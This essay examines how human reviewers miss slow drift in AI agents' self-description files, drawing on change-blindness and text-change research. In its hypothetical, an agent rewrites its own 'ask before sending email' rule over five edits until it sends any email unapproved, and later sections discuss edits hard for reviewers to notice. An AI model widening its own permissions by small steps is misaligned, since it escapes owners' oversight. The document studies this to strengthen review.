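# Change blindness, shifting baselines and slow drift in text: what human reviewers miss

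## What it takes to notice a slow change in a text

People often miss changes they easily see once someone points them out. Psychologists call this change blindness and have studied it mainly with pictures and films. Related failures occur when people compare something's present state with an earlier one, as when a fisheries scientist estimates how far a stock has declined or an engineer decides whether a worn part is still within its usual limits. People who supervise AI agents now face the same difficulty. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps and sessions, and many agents store notes and a description of their own role and rules. A reviewer who reads this text every week or month hopes to notice if the agent's aims are changing.

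Most agents run on language models that retain nothing from one session to the next, so agent software saves text to files and loads it again later. OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, keeps these as ordinary text files in one folder, where the owner can open and edit them. Its documentation page *Agent workspace* says that a file named SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and that the program loads it every session. SOUL.md is a self-description file, meaning a stored text that states the agent's role, values and rules and is present in every session. Other files hold the agent's notes, also called persistent memory, which consist of daily logs and a long-term record of what the agent has noted about its work and its owner. The agent can rewrite both its notes and its self-description. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for a new agent, includes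 the sentence "This file is yours to evolve" and asks the agent to tell the user about any change. Because the model receives the file before it does any work, an edit can alter its behaviour at once, and *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) likens such a file to a constitution for that reason.

### A rule that moves in five edits

A hypothetical agent handles its owner's correspondence. Its self-description file contains the rule "Always ask before sending email", which is a little stricter than the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" in one copy of OpenClaw's template. A periodic human reviewer reads the file only on the first day of each month. Between each reading and the next, the agent edits the rule once and records a reason.

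| Version | Rule | Reason for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always ask before sending email. | (original) |
| 1 | Always ask before sending email, except to confirm a meeting the owner has accepted. | The owner approved every one of these without changes. |
| 2 | Ask before sending email, except for routine replies. | Thank-you notes are as harmless as meeting confirmations. |
| 3 | Send routine email. Ask before sending anything important. | Same rule, shorter. |
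| 4 | Send email. Ask first if in doubt. | "Important" was vague and led to needless questions. |
| 5 | Send email and report afterwards. | Doubts are now rare, and the owner can correct mistakes from the report. |

Any of these reasons would satisfy a busy owner. The third edit looks like tidying, but it drops the word "replies", so the agent may now start a correspondence, and it leaves open what happens to email that is neither routine nor important. By version 5, the agent can send any email without the owner's permission, which the original rule required for every email. An owner would probably have wanted to think that change over if it had been proposed all at once, but it never was. Drift is the total difference between the original and the present state after many small changes. Tallam considers it the main danger with agents that modify themselves, where updates that are reasonable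 one at a time together produce behaviour nobody explicitly authorized.

### Three ways to fail

A detection failure occurs when the reviewer does not see that anything has changed, as when the reviewer opens version 3 a month after reading version 2 and takes it for the same rule. Change blindness is the best-studied form. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) recounts an experiment in which a stranger asked a passer-by for directions, two people carried a door between the two, and a different stranger took the first one's place behind the door. About half of the passers-by carried on without noticing. Detection failures can also have more ordinary causes, such as a reviewer skipping the paragraph.

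A reviewer can see every altered word and still miss how far a text has drifted. Suppose that at the fourth edit the software shows a diff, a display of the differences between two versions of a text. The reviewer accurately compares version 4 with version 3 and finds a small change, but version 3 had already moved a long way from the original. This is a reference failure, an accurate comparison with a version that has itself drifted. The earlier state used for comparison is the baseline, and a shifting baseline moves along with the thing being judged, so drift looks small. The term comes from fisheries science, where each generation of researchers may take as normal the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers.

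By the fifth edit the reviewer may know that the agent once needed the owner's permission and no longer does, but let the change stand because five months of email have caused no trouble. This is acceptance, in which the reviewer sees the change and judges it harmless. The corresponding process in organizations is called normalization of deviance. People come to treat repeated departures from their own standard as acceptable, and they take each departure that ends well as a reason to allow the next, as happened with the damaged seals on the space shuttle before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. Acceptance can be reasonable, since an owner who has read five months of sensible email may have good grounds for trusting the agent with more. It is a failure when the reviewer would have refused the same change on the first day and has since learned nothing relevant.

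A diff helps a reviewer who cannot see what has changed. A fixed original, an approved version that nobody alters afterwards, helps a reviewer whose baseline has shifted. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation in which each agent has a fixed profile as well as an editable one. Neither a diff nor a fixed original helps much if the reviewer has seen the whole change and does not mind it.

### Two models of repeated review

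Does a reviewer who keeps looking eventually catch a slow change? Two simple models give opposite answers.

In the threshold model, the reviewer flags a change only if it exceeds a certain size. Suppose the threshold is 10 on some scale of how much a rule has changed, and each edit moves the rule by 4 in the same direction. After five edits the rule has moved by 20, twice the threshold, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it will never flag a change, however many edits follow. If the same reviewer compared each version with the original, they would object at the third edit, when the distance reaches 12. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes an automated check that also uses a fixed baseline. A program asks the agent a fixed set of questions, reduces the answers to a string of symbols, and reports drift when the string differs from a stored baseline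 in more than a set number of places.

Some evidence from vision fits the threshold model. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated the view of a scene one degree at a time, and viewers often came to regard a considerably different view as the original. Viewers who had missed the rotation still reliably noticed when the scene jumped back to its starting position in a single step.

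The chance model has no threshold. The reviewer flags each step with some probability p, however small the step is. The probability of missing one step is then 1 − p. If the steps are independent, the probability of missing all n of them is (1 − p)^n, and the probability of flagging at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.05, a reviewer has a 23% chance of flagging at least one of the five edits to the email rule. The chance rises to about 64% over 20 edits and passes 95% at 59. Under this model, an agent whose rules change in many small steps is more likely to attract attention than one whose rules change in a few.

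The disagreement is over how p changes as the steps get smaller. If a drift of fixed total size is divided into more equal steps and p stays at 0.05, the reviewer gets more chances to flag it. If p shrinks in proportion to step size, the chance of at least one flag barely changes: it is 67% for five steps with p = 0.2, 64% for 20 steps with p = 0.05, and 63% for 100 steps with p = 0.01. If p falls faster than step size, smaller steps make the drift harder to catch. For example, if p falls with the square of step size, going from five steps to 20 lowers p from 0.2 to 0.0125 and the overall chance from 67% to 22%. The threshold model is the extreme case, in which p is zero below a certain step size. Whether reviewers reliably miss gradual drift therefore depends on how quickly p falls with step size, which arithmetic alone cannot establish.

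The figure of 64% also assumes that a miss at one reading has no bearing on the next, but a reviewer who skims in March probably skims in April too. Suppose that half of all reviewers never flag anything and the other half flag one edit in ten. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer flags at least one of 20 edits falls to 44%. The probability p is also unlikely to stay constant as edits get smaller. A reviewer who flags 5% of vanishingly small edits must also flag about 5% of unchanged passages, and colleagues will soon stop taking the flags seriously.

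Even a genuine flag concerns only one step. Suppose the reviewer asks why the agent rearranged the rule in the third edit. The answer is that the new wording is shorter, and the reviewer finds this roughly true and approves version 3. The reviewer has flagged a step but missed the drift. To see it, the reviewer would have had to go back to version 0, or at least connect this query with others about the same rule. Under the chance model with p = 0.05, a reviewer of 20 edits has only a 26% chance of raising two or more flags that could be connected. The formula therefore gives the probability that the reviewer has an occasion to look back, not the probability that the reviewer does so.

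### Watching a change and comparing snapshots

Most research on change blindness concerns people who are looking at a scene while it changes or who look away for a moment. Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, separates three easily confused tasks: seeing a change in progress, seeing that something has changed since an earlier look, and finding a difference between two things. An abrupt change in front of a viewer produces a transient, a brief visual signal that normally draws attention to the spot. Viewers miss the change when a blink or a flicker hides the transient, or when the change is too slow to produce one. A periodic reviewer never sees a transient, because the agent edited the file between two readings.

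That leaves memory and comparison. Simons and Ambinder point out that to detect a change, a viewer must have stored the earlier state and must also compare it with the present one. In some experiments, people who had missed a change could still pick out both the old and the new object at better than chance, so they had stored the information but failed to compare it. With slow changes, the memory itself may be inadequate. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, conclude that people who missed a gradual colour change had a precise but fragile memory of its latest stages and a lasting memory too coarse to distinguish the stages.

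An older study of reading comes closer to the reviewer's task when text is read days apart. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analyses an experiment by co-author Susan Zimny, who had people read 18 short texts about everyday events such as going to the movies. The readers then judged whether test sentences had appeared in the text. Some sentences were verbatim, some were paraphrases that differed by a word or by word order, some stated things a reader could infer, and others were new. One group took the test immediately, and others took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days. The researchers compared how often people accepted each type of sentence to estimate separately how well they remembered the exact wording, the content of the sentences and the situation the text described.

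Readers remembered exact wording only in the immediate test. Their memory for content started strong and faded, but was still above zero after four days, while their memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Right after reading, they were strict about claiming to have seen a sentence, but after four days they would claim it on much weaker evidence. For the email rule, these results suggest that after a month, a reviewer who relies on memory is unlikely to notice a rewording, is more likely to notice a change in what the rule permits, and will tend to find the whole file familiar. If the reviewer remembers only that the agent has a rule about asking before it sends email, versions 0 to 4 will all match that memory, because they all contain the word "ask".

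These findings apply only loosely to reviewers. Zimny's readers saw each text once, whereas a reviewer may have read the same file many times, and Kintsch and colleagues caution that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task. A reviewer is also looking for changes, and Rensink reports that change blindness is generally much lower when viewers have been told to expect a change, though it does not disappear. Knowledge of the subject helps too. Simons and Ambinder cite a study in which experts in American football were better than novices at detecting meaningful changes to pictures of play. A reviewer who has thought about what the email rule is for may likewise be quicker to see that "in doubt" has replaced "important". Simons and Ambinder also warn that people vastly overestimate their ability to notice changes, especially unexpected ones, so a reviewer's confidence that the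 file has not changed is weak evidence that it hasn't.

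## Photographs that change slowly in full view

In an ordinary change-blindness experiment, something interrupts the view at the moment of the change. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, introduced a version that many later researchers adopted. A photograph alternates with an altered copy, and a blank grey screen appears between pictures for 80 milliseconds, so the display flickers. The cycle repeats until the viewer presses a key or a minute has passed, and the viewer then has to describe the change. In each of the 48 photographs, one object or area changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. Viewers knew which kinds of change to expect.

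Viewers still took a long time to find the changes. They needed an average of 17.1 alternations, or about 11 seconds, when the change affected something nobody had mentioned when asked to describe the scene, and 7.3 when it affected something most people had mentioned. A railing that shifted behind a group of people took about 16 alternations to find, whereas a helicopter that moved roughly as far took four. Some photographs required more than 80. Without the blanks, viewers needed only 1.4 alternations, less than a second. Even with the blanks, they found changes quickly if a word on the screen had named the right object beforehand, so the flicker had not made the objects hard to see.

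Rensink and colleagues explain this by attention. The blank screen produces signals all over the picture, which swamp the brief signal from the change that would have shown viewers where to look. Viewers then have to search object by object, usually starting with whatever seems most interesting. The same researchers also flashed a few small patches elsewhere in the picture at the moment of the change, without covering the change itself. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) report in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* that viewers still had considerable trouble, though less than with blanks.

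All these experiments included some disruption, and most researchers assumed that change blindness required one. They reasoned that if one thing in a picture changes while everything else stays still, the change should attract attention. Simons and colleagues suspected that a change could be large enough to see but too gradual to attract attention.

### Twelve-second dissolves

The researchers dissolved each photograph into its altered version over 12 seconds, in 144 small steps that looked continuous. In one experiment an object, such as the chimney of a house, faded in or out, and in the other an object or area changed colour. Viewers knew what kind of change to look for, watched the whole dissolve and then clicked on the place that had changed. A second group saw the original picture for 11.25 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture. A third group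 saw a single picture and guessed what would change. To check that the changes were easy to see, the researchers showed nine other people the two pictures swapped instantly, with no blank between them.

| Condition | Objects added or removed | Colours changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instant swap, no blank | 97% | 92% |
| Gradual dissolve | 64.3% | 31% |
| Swap across a blank screen | 57.4% | 41% |
| Guess from one picture | 16.1% | 20% |

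For changes to objects, the difference in detection between the gradual dissolve and the blank screen could easily be due to chance. For changes in colour, viewers did worse when the change happened in front of them than when a blank screen hid it, although the groups had only 12 people each and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Simons and colleagues had expected colour changes to be harder to notice. A half-faded chimney is transparent, which looks odd in a photograph, but a car halfway between two colours looks normal.

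These rates count any click close to the right spot, including lucky guesses. If viewers who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, they detected only about 14% of the colour changes when the change was gradual, against 26% when it happened across a blank. With the same correction, the figures for object changes are 57% when gradual and 49% across a blank. People therefore missed many slow changes in full view, and they missed colour changes much more often than object changes.

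Simons and colleagues suggest that a blank screen can help viewers detect a change because it alters their strategy. Viewers who expect a blank know they will need to remember the picture, while those watching a dissolve may trust that any visible change will attract their attention, and so make no effort to memorise it. One participant in a pilot study realised this partway through. She studied the picture at the start, shut her eyes until the end of the film and then looked again, which turned a slow change into an abrupt one. The researchers call their explanation speculative and do not report the participant's score.

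There is some evidence that trying to memorise a scene is not enough. In *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000) showed people the original picture for eight seconds before the flicker began and asked them to remember as much as possible. These participants found the changes no faster than people who had no preview. A simpler explanation for the blank's advantage involves no strategy. Simons and colleagues note that two glances on either side of a blank differ by the whole change, whereas two glances during a dissolve differ by only part of it. The participant who shut her eyes was also comparing views that differed by the whole change, whether or not she remembered the picture any better.

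### Faces and cartoon cars

People can miss a slow change in someone's expression, even though they are usually quick to read faces. For *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions* (2006), David, Laloyaux and colleagues photographed scenes with three actors and slowly changed either one actor's expression or the colour of an object. Viewers had seen an example and knew they were looking for a gradual change, but only 15% saw the change of expression within a single 12-second trial. Detection was about three times as high when a blank screen separated the pictures. When the pictures changed abruptly with no blank, viewers identified 81% to 85% of the changes.

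Expressions were still easier than colours in the same scenes. The rates look much lower than those for the dissolving photographs, but David and colleagues discarded trials in which the viewer admitted to guessing. Their 15% is close to the 14% that remains for slow colour changes in the dissolving photographs after correcting for guesses.

*A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Each of 923 people watched one 20-second cartoon video online. A large object or surface near the centre, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds, while one to three other details each changed within a second. Participants knew that features of the picture might change, but not that some would change slowly. Afterwards they described any changes they had noticed, and the researchers counted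 even a vague mention of the right object. Participants reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones.

That comparison does not isolate speed, because the quick changes involved different objects, but a smaller comparison does. In three of the pictures, an object changed from yellow to orange. None of the 50 people who saw this happen slowly reported it. When 32 other people saw the same objects make the same change quickly, nearly 80% reported it. The researchers had picked these three pictures because nobody had noticed the slow version, so the zero probably exaggerates the effect a little, but selection cannot account for a gap that large.

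The slow version took 192 frames to make the change that the quick version made in about 12. If the chance of noticing each step had fallen in proportion to its size, roughly as many people should have noticed the slow version as the quick one. Nobody did, and although a result of zero out of 50 allows a true rate as high as 6%, that is still far below the quick version's 80%. So for colours on a screen, the chance of noticing a step falls faster than the size of the step, which is much closer to the threshold model than to the chance model with a fixed p. This arithmetic is crude, since people do not inspect each frame separately, and the rate at which detection falls could be quite different for text.

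To test whether the quick changes distracted people from the slow one, Frey and colleagues showed 58 people three videos each with no quick changes. The viewers reported 4 of the 174 slow changes. Practice did not help much either. In another experiment, 132 people watched five videos and answered a question about changes after each. Four of them noticed a slow change, and none noticed a second one. These videos also came from the set in which nobody had noticed the change before, so detection rates below 1% are an extreme. David and colleagues found a slight improvement across trials, just short of statistical significance, but their viewers knew that the changes would be gradual.

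Frey and colleagues cannot rule out that viewers would have seen more if they had tried harder, or that they were searching in a way better suited to quick changes. Viewers were more likely to notice a change between distant colours, such as purple and orange, and often mentioned the pink that appeared in between. A shade with its own name may be easier to notice than a slightly different purple. These colours may also have changed faster, or changed more in brightness.

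### Seeing the past in the present

Viewers who miss a slow change rarely notice at the end that the car used to be yellow. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, argue that this is due to serial dependence, a tendency to perceive an object as more similar to its recent appearance than it really is. The tendency is usually harmless, because most objects do not change colour while someone looks at them, and it keeps small variations in the light from looking like changes in the object. During a slow change, however, it could hide each new step.

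People watched a video of a cartoon couch whose hue shifted gradually, and the video stopped at a random point, after 40 seconds at most. In one experiment, 198 people chose the couch's current hue from a colour wheel while the couch was still on the screen, and 78.3% of them had not noticed any change in its colour. The chosen hues tended to match an earlier state of the couch, and the error grew as the couch moved further from its starting colour. After the longest videos, the typical answer matched the couch's hue from about 27 seconds earlier. In a separate experiment, in which people answered after the couch had disappeared, the lag was about 13 seconds. The same bias appeared in 12 laboratory participants who did many trials and knew what to expect.

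Frey and Whitney then replaced the couch with a boat of the same hue when they asked the question. The average error shrank from about 18 degrees of hue to about 6, so most of the bias was specific to the couch and did not apply to colour in general. More people (53%) also said they had noticed a change, but some may have meant the switch from couch to boat. The experiments are good evidence that serial dependence distorts judgments of slowly changing colours. They are weaker evidence that it causes the blindness, because people who had noticed the change also gave answers biased towards the past.

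The growing error is hard to reconcile with Hollingworth and Henderson's conclusion, from their slowly rotating scenes, that viewers update their visual memory after each step even if they don't notice it. If memory kept up fully, the error should have stayed small. Among people who had missed the couch's change, the hue they chose hardly shifted as the couch's color did. The two findings may not conflict directly, since one concerns the viewpoint of a whole scene and the other an exact hue.

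The coarse lasting memory that Frey and colleagues found would not help viewers much either. After another detailed picture erased their short-lived visual memory, people were equally likely to accept the object's first and last colours as the one they had just seen, and they usually rejected only a very different colour. Whether memory follows the change, lags behind it or blurs it, the viewer has no distinct memory of the original to compare with the current picture.

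### How well people think they would do

Most people expect to do much better than this. In a 2000 study, Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons told participants about changes in a film, showed them stills and asked whether they would have noticed. According to Verywell Mind's *Why Change Blindness Happens to Us*, 83% predicted that they would, but only 11% had noticed in the original experiments with the film. Psychologists call this overconfidence "change blindness blindness". The comparison is a little unfair, since someone who has just heard about a change knows where to look, but an owner who finds out about an edit and thinks it could not have been missed is in the same position.

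In *Change blindness blindness*, Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) found that viewers missed more changes when they were not looking for any, especially in complex scenes. When asked to predict the results, participants expected that looking for changes would make no difference.

Confidence in a particular answer is sometimes more informative. David and colleagues found that viewers were less confident about slow changes, which they usually missed, than about changes across a blank. But those viewers knew that every trial contained a change, so when they saw nothing, they knew they had missed it. In Frey and Whitney's boat experiment, people did not know in advance that anything would change, and most were highly confident in their answers whether or not they reported a change. A reviewer who opens a file without knowing whether the agent has edited it is more like the people in the boat experiment.

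### A reviewer never watches the text change

A periodic reviewer sees no transient whether the agent rewrote a rule all at once or in ten small steps, so the missing transient cannot explain why a reviewer would miss a gradual change more often than an abrupt one. The 12% and 15% detection rates do not apply to periodic reviewers, because they come from people who watched the change happen. Serial dependence is also an unlikely cause, because Frey and Whitney found that it reached back about 20 seconds, and nothing suggests that it connects two readings a month apart.

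The reviewer has more in common with the people who saw a blank screen between two pictures. They knew there was exactly one change, waited a quarter of a second and still missed about half of the changes. A reviewer has to remember the file for a month and does not know whether anything has changed. But a reader goes through a text sentence by sentence and may have good reason to care what it says, whereas the colour of a cartoon car has no consequences. Experiments in which researchers change words between two readings give a better estimate of what reviewers miss than experiments with photographs.

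Some findings from the image experiments do not depend on a transient. When nothing draws attention to a change, people search according to their interests, and reviewers probably do too. An owner may check the rule about payments every month and pass over a sentence about tone, much as viewers found the helicopter long before the railing. The size of a change may also be a poor guide to whether anyone notices it. In the dissolving photographs, Simons and colleagues did not find that people reliably detected larger changed areas more often. In a file, a one-word edit that removes a requirement can easily look less important than a rewritten paragraph. A note from the agent naming the edited rule would direct the reviewer to the change, as the word on the screen did for viewers in the flicker experiment, provided that it names the right rule.

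The strategy of the participant who shut her eyes also applies to text, because a reviewer who reads at intervals always has an earlier and a later version to compare. Software can save the earlier version exactly, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory, as she did with the first picture.

Without a saved copy, reading the file more often could make drift harder to notice. Less would change between readings, and a reviewer who missed a change might remember the edited text as the original, much as viewers did with Hollingworth and Henderson's rotating scenes. Reading less often would leave larger differences to find but more time to forget the old wording. No experiment with images covers gaps of weeks, so this research can't show which schedule is better.

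People can also be overconfident about detecting changes when there is no visual transient. In follow-up experiments, they still overestimated their ability when a long delay separated the two views, as it normally does for a reviewer. An owner who opens the file to look up a setting, sees nothing strange and counts that as the month's review is probably making the mistake that Beck and colleagues describe, because people detect changes better when they look for them on purpose.

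## Words changed between two readings of a short text

A person who reopens a file compares the words on the screen with a memory of earlier words. Psychologists study a similar comparison in the laboratory by showing people a short text, taking it away, and showing it again, sometimes with one word replaced. Sanford, Sturt and colleagues, in *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, called this the "text-change-blindness task" and modelled it on the experiments with pictures. They mainly wanted to know how much of a word's meaning readers store. They reasoned that if a reader cannot tell that "hat" has become "cap", what the reader stored must fit both words.

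*Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments in which people read short texts twice. The screen went blank after the first reading, and then the text came back, sometimes with one word changed. Readers knew that words could change, and their task was to spot the changes.

One text describes a stag night at a pub and mentions that Jamie really liked the cider. When readers saw the text again, "cider" had changed to either "beer" or "music". Readers noticed nearly all the changes to an unrelated word such as "music", but missed more changes to a related word such as "beer".

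The researchers also varied which part of the sentence was emphasised, which linguists call the focus. "It was Jamie who really liked the cider" emphasises Jamie, while "What Jamie really liked was the cider" emphasises the drink. In the second experiment, an earlier sentence set the emphasis. The hat in "the man with the hat" matters if everybody was wondering which man had got into trouble, but it is incidental if they were wondering what was going on that night. In both experiments, emphasis helped readers notice related changes but made no difference to unrelated ones.

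A rule in an agent's self-description file can have the same structure. "It is the owner who approves outgoing email" emphasises the owner. If the agent replaced "approves" with "reviews", the new word would be closely related to the old one and outside the emphasis, the combination that readers in these experiments missed most. The change would also let the agent send email first and show it to the owner later.

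### Reading that is good enough

Sturt and colleagues explain their results by proposing that readers represent a text only well enough for their purpose. Someone reading about a night at the pub may store "cider" only as "a drink", a description that fits "beer" but not "music". Emphasis makes the reader store the word in finer detail, so that "beer" no longer fits. The researchers call this level of detail the granularity of the representation.

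The best-known example of good-enough reading, the Moses illusion, involves a single text rather than two versions. People asked whether Moses put two of each animal on the Ark usually fail to notice that the builder of the Ark was Noah. Moses is similar enough to Noah, another Old Testament figure connected with water, that readers miss the error. Sanford, Price and Sanford (2009) recount in *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences* that people are more likely to catch the error when the sentence begins "It was Moses who".

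Readers also overlook contradictions within a single sentence. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, had people read about Amanda, who was bouncing all over the place because she had taken too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often reported nothing odd. Less skilled readers had particular trouble with phrases that contradict themselves, such as "tranquillizing stimulants". How often people catch such errors varies with the instructions and with how demanding the text is, according to *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow.

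The reader of the Moses sentence has to check it against general knowledge, whereas a reviewer has to compare a file with an earlier version. Even so, these illusions make it more plausible that people who missed "beer" had read the word and understood the sentence, but hadn't stored enough to tell the two drinks apart. They also suggest that a reviewer can't count on noticing when an edited rule contradicts another a few lines away.

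### Emphasis, difficulty and relevance

Later experiments, mostly by the same Glasgow group and its collaborators, varied the reading conditions. Sanford, Price and Sanford played short stories to ninety people twice, first in a man's voice and then in a woman's, and asked them to say exactly what had changed. In one story, Simon sits down on a chair, which became either a seat or a rock. The researchers also included a version of each sentence with no special emphasis, to test whether emphasising one thing makes people worse at noticing changes to another.

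Bohan and Filik, in *Perspective effects during reading*, varied the reader's purpose. Their 32 participants read four-sentence stories about two characters, knowing that they would have to answer a question about the one they were assigned. In a story about a cookery school, John is good at making "cakes", a word that changed to either "buns" or "sweets" on the second reading. Only readers assigned to John had a reason to care about the cakes. The typeface also changed between readings, so that nobody could detect the new word from the look of the page.

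| Condition | Changes to a closely related word noticed | Changes to a more distant word noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken, emphasis on the word | 81% | 91% |
| Spoken, no special emphasis | 66% | 83% |
| Spoken, emphasis elsewhere | 56% | 74% |
| Written, word relevant to the reader's character | 49% | 80% |
| Written, word not relevant | 34% | 60% |

In every row, people noticed fewer of the closely related changes. When the emphasis was elsewhere in the sentence, they noticed about ten percentage points fewer changes of either kind than in a neutral sentence. Speakers naturally lengthened the emphasised words and varied their pitch more, so some of the benefit in the top row probably comes from how the words were spoken. But in the written experiment the sentences were identical, and relevance alone increased detection by 15 to 20 points.

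The results in the table fit the granularity explanation less well. If emphasis works by making the stored meaning finer, it should help with "seat" much more than with "rock". In the spoken stories it helped with both. The extra benefit for related words was reliable across listeners but not across stories, so it may have come from a few of the texts. Relevance helped with distant changes at least as much as with close ones. Bohan and Filik suggest that the original experiments looked different because readers noticed close to 100% of the unrelated changes with or without emphasis, which left almost no room for emphasis to help.

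Making sentences harder to process has a similar across-the-board effect. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005), in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, compared constructions like "the clerk who called the manager" with ones like "the clerk whom the manager called", which take more effort. They also made it harder to keep track of the people and things a sentence referred to. Readers noticed fewer changes in the harder sentences, although they still understood them. The loss was not concentrated in related words, possibly because readers under load had stored the word in the usual detail but found it harder to retrieve. Either way, a reviewer can understand a long rule with two exceptions and still not notice that one of its verbs is new.

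Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2006), in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, found that readers noticed more changes to words in italics. Agents often format their files with headings and bold type, and an edit to a bold word is presumably easier to catch than one in plain text.

### Reading for a purpose

In a second experiment, Bohan and Filik used one continuous story of 60 paragraphs, which is closer in length to a real file. In the story, a house-buyer and a burglar both look round a house, and each participant read the whole story from the point of view of one of them. Participants saw each paragraph twice before moving to the next. All the changes were small. Some were to details that would interest the buyer, such as "spacious" to "roomy", and others were to details that would interest the burglar, such as "radio" to "hi-fi".

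The researchers also measured working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else, by asking people to read sets of sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. High scorers noticed between 72% and 81% of the changes, whichever character they were reading for. Low scorers noticed 87% or 88% of the changes relevant to their character but only 52% to 58% of the others. Averaged over both kinds of change, low scorers noticed about 71% and high scorers about 76%, so the groups differed mostly in how they distributed their attention.

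The low-scoring group had only 11 people, five or six for each character, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The pattern is still plausible, and it resembles the way viewers of photographs found changes to interesting objects first. An owner also reads with particular worries in mind, and if the agent's aims are changing in a way the owner has not thought of, the owner will pay less attention to the sentence that shows it.

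### Flags on passages that have not changed

Experiments that count only correctly named changes do not measure how often people report a change when there is none. A later experiment in Glasgow, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, did measure this. The students read each three-sentence text twice, with half a second between readings, then pressed a button for "change" or "no change". Every altered word became a closely related one, such as "kitten" to "puppy" or "burglary" to "robbery".

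Students reported 78% of the changes when the context emphasised the changed word and 66% when it did not. They also reported changes in 16% and 21% of the unchanged texts, respectively. If students who noticed nothing pressed "change" at those same rates, they actually detected about 73% of the changes with emphasis and 57% without.

False alarms matter more in a file where little has changed. Suppose five passages out of a hundred have changed since the last reading, and a reviewer performs as the students did without emphasis. The reviewer would correctly flag about three passages and wrongly flag about twenty. In practice, reviewers would probably be more cautious than the students, because half of the texts the students read had changed. More caution would reduce false alarms, but reviewers would also miss more real changes.

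The eye-tracker showed that when students wrongly answered "no change", they had still spent longer on the altered phrase than on unaltered ones, about 0.7 seconds instead of 0.55. They had registered the new word without being aware of it, so failing to report a change does not prove that a reader has lost all memory of the old word. This analysis used only the 19 students who had missed enough changes, and it offers an owner no practical help, since people cannot consult their own eye movements.

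Students did not look longer at a word during the first reading when it was emphasised. This counts against the explanation that people remember emphasised words because they spend more time on them. It also suggests that telling reviewers to read slowly may not replace telling them what to look for.

### Readers who noticed nearly everything

Some experiments of this type produce little change blindness. In *Change detection: The effects of linguistic focus, hierarchical word level and proficiency* (2010), Kennette, Wurm and Van Havermaet gave people pairs of sentences in which the subject could change to a more general word ("flower" to "plant"), a more specific word ("flower" to "rose") or an unrelated one ("flower" to "prince"). People who spoke only English noticed nearly all the changes of every type.

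Kennette and colleagues' readers could easily detect the change from "flower" to "plant", so a change from the specific to the general is not inherently undetectable. This result matters as much as the misses because the same kind of change can widen a rule, as it widened the agent's permission in the email example.

The length of the text probably explains the difference. These readers had to remember a single sentence, while Sturt and colleagues' readers had to remember several. In a classic experiment on memory for speech, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When the test came straight after the original sentence, they were good at detecting every kind of change, including a switch between active and passive voice. After another 80 syllables (roughly 55 words), they were close to guessing about changes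 in form but still good at detecting changes in meaning. People seem to remember the exact wording of a sentence for about as long as it takes to understand it, and after that to remember mainly its meaning.

Kennette and colleagues also tested bilingual readers, who saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, so they had to compare meanings rather than exact words. They noticed unrelated changes more often than related ones, and changes to emphasised words more often than changes to other words, much like the readers in Glasgow. A reviewer who last read a file a month ago is in a similar position because they remember little of the exact wording. The bilinguals are therefore probably a better guide to periodic review than the monolinguals, even though both groups read the second sentence soon after the first.

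People remember only the approximate meaning of a text, so they can miss edits that change its meaning as well as its wording. Readers who had supposedly kept the meaning of a story still missed the change between "cider" and "beer", though the two words mean different things. An edit can likewise change a rule somewhat and still fit the meaning a reader remembers. In the experiment with recorded passages, listeners caught changes that altered what a whole sentence said. Replacing one drink with another changes very little of what a story says, unless the drink is important to the story.

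### Small steps in meaning

Approximate memory seems to allow drift. A reader who stores "routine replies" as something like "harmless email" will let "routine email" pass because it fits what they stored. At the next reading they store the new phrase, again approximately, and the next small edit fits that. Under this account, a reader's memory behaves like the threshold model, with the threshold set by how coarsely the reader stored the rule.

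The detection rates support this less well than one might expect. Before their first experiment, Bohan and Filik had other people rate how closely the words in each pair were related, from 1 for closely related to 7 for unrelated. The close changes averaged 2.3 and the distant ones 4.9, so the distant changes were two to three times as large, depending on where the scale's true zero lies. For words that were not relevant to the reader's character, people noticed 34% of the close changes and 60% of the distant ones. If two close changes add up to one distant change, and missing one doesn't affect the chance of noticing the next, the chance of noticing at least one is 56%. If it takes three, the chance is 71%. So dividing the change into smaller steps would make hardly any difference or would help the reader slightly.

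For relevant words, readers would have a 74% chance of noticing at least one of two small changes and an 87% chance with three, compared with 80% for a single large change. Splitting a change into small steps would hide it even less well in the spoken stories. With no special emphasis, people noticed 66% of the close changes and 83% of the distant ones, and two close changes would give them an 89% chance of noticing at least one.

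This arithmetic is rough, because ratings of relatedness are not distances, three small edits may not all shift the meaning in the same direction, and misses may not be independent. The experiments also included only two sizes of change, and detection could drop sharply for edits smaller than "cakes" to "buns". But over the range tested, the chance of noticing a changed word fell roughly in proportion to the size of the change, or more slowly. With slowly changing colours, it fell much faster. So for text that people reread within seconds, there is no good evidence that many small edits are harder to catch than one large edit.

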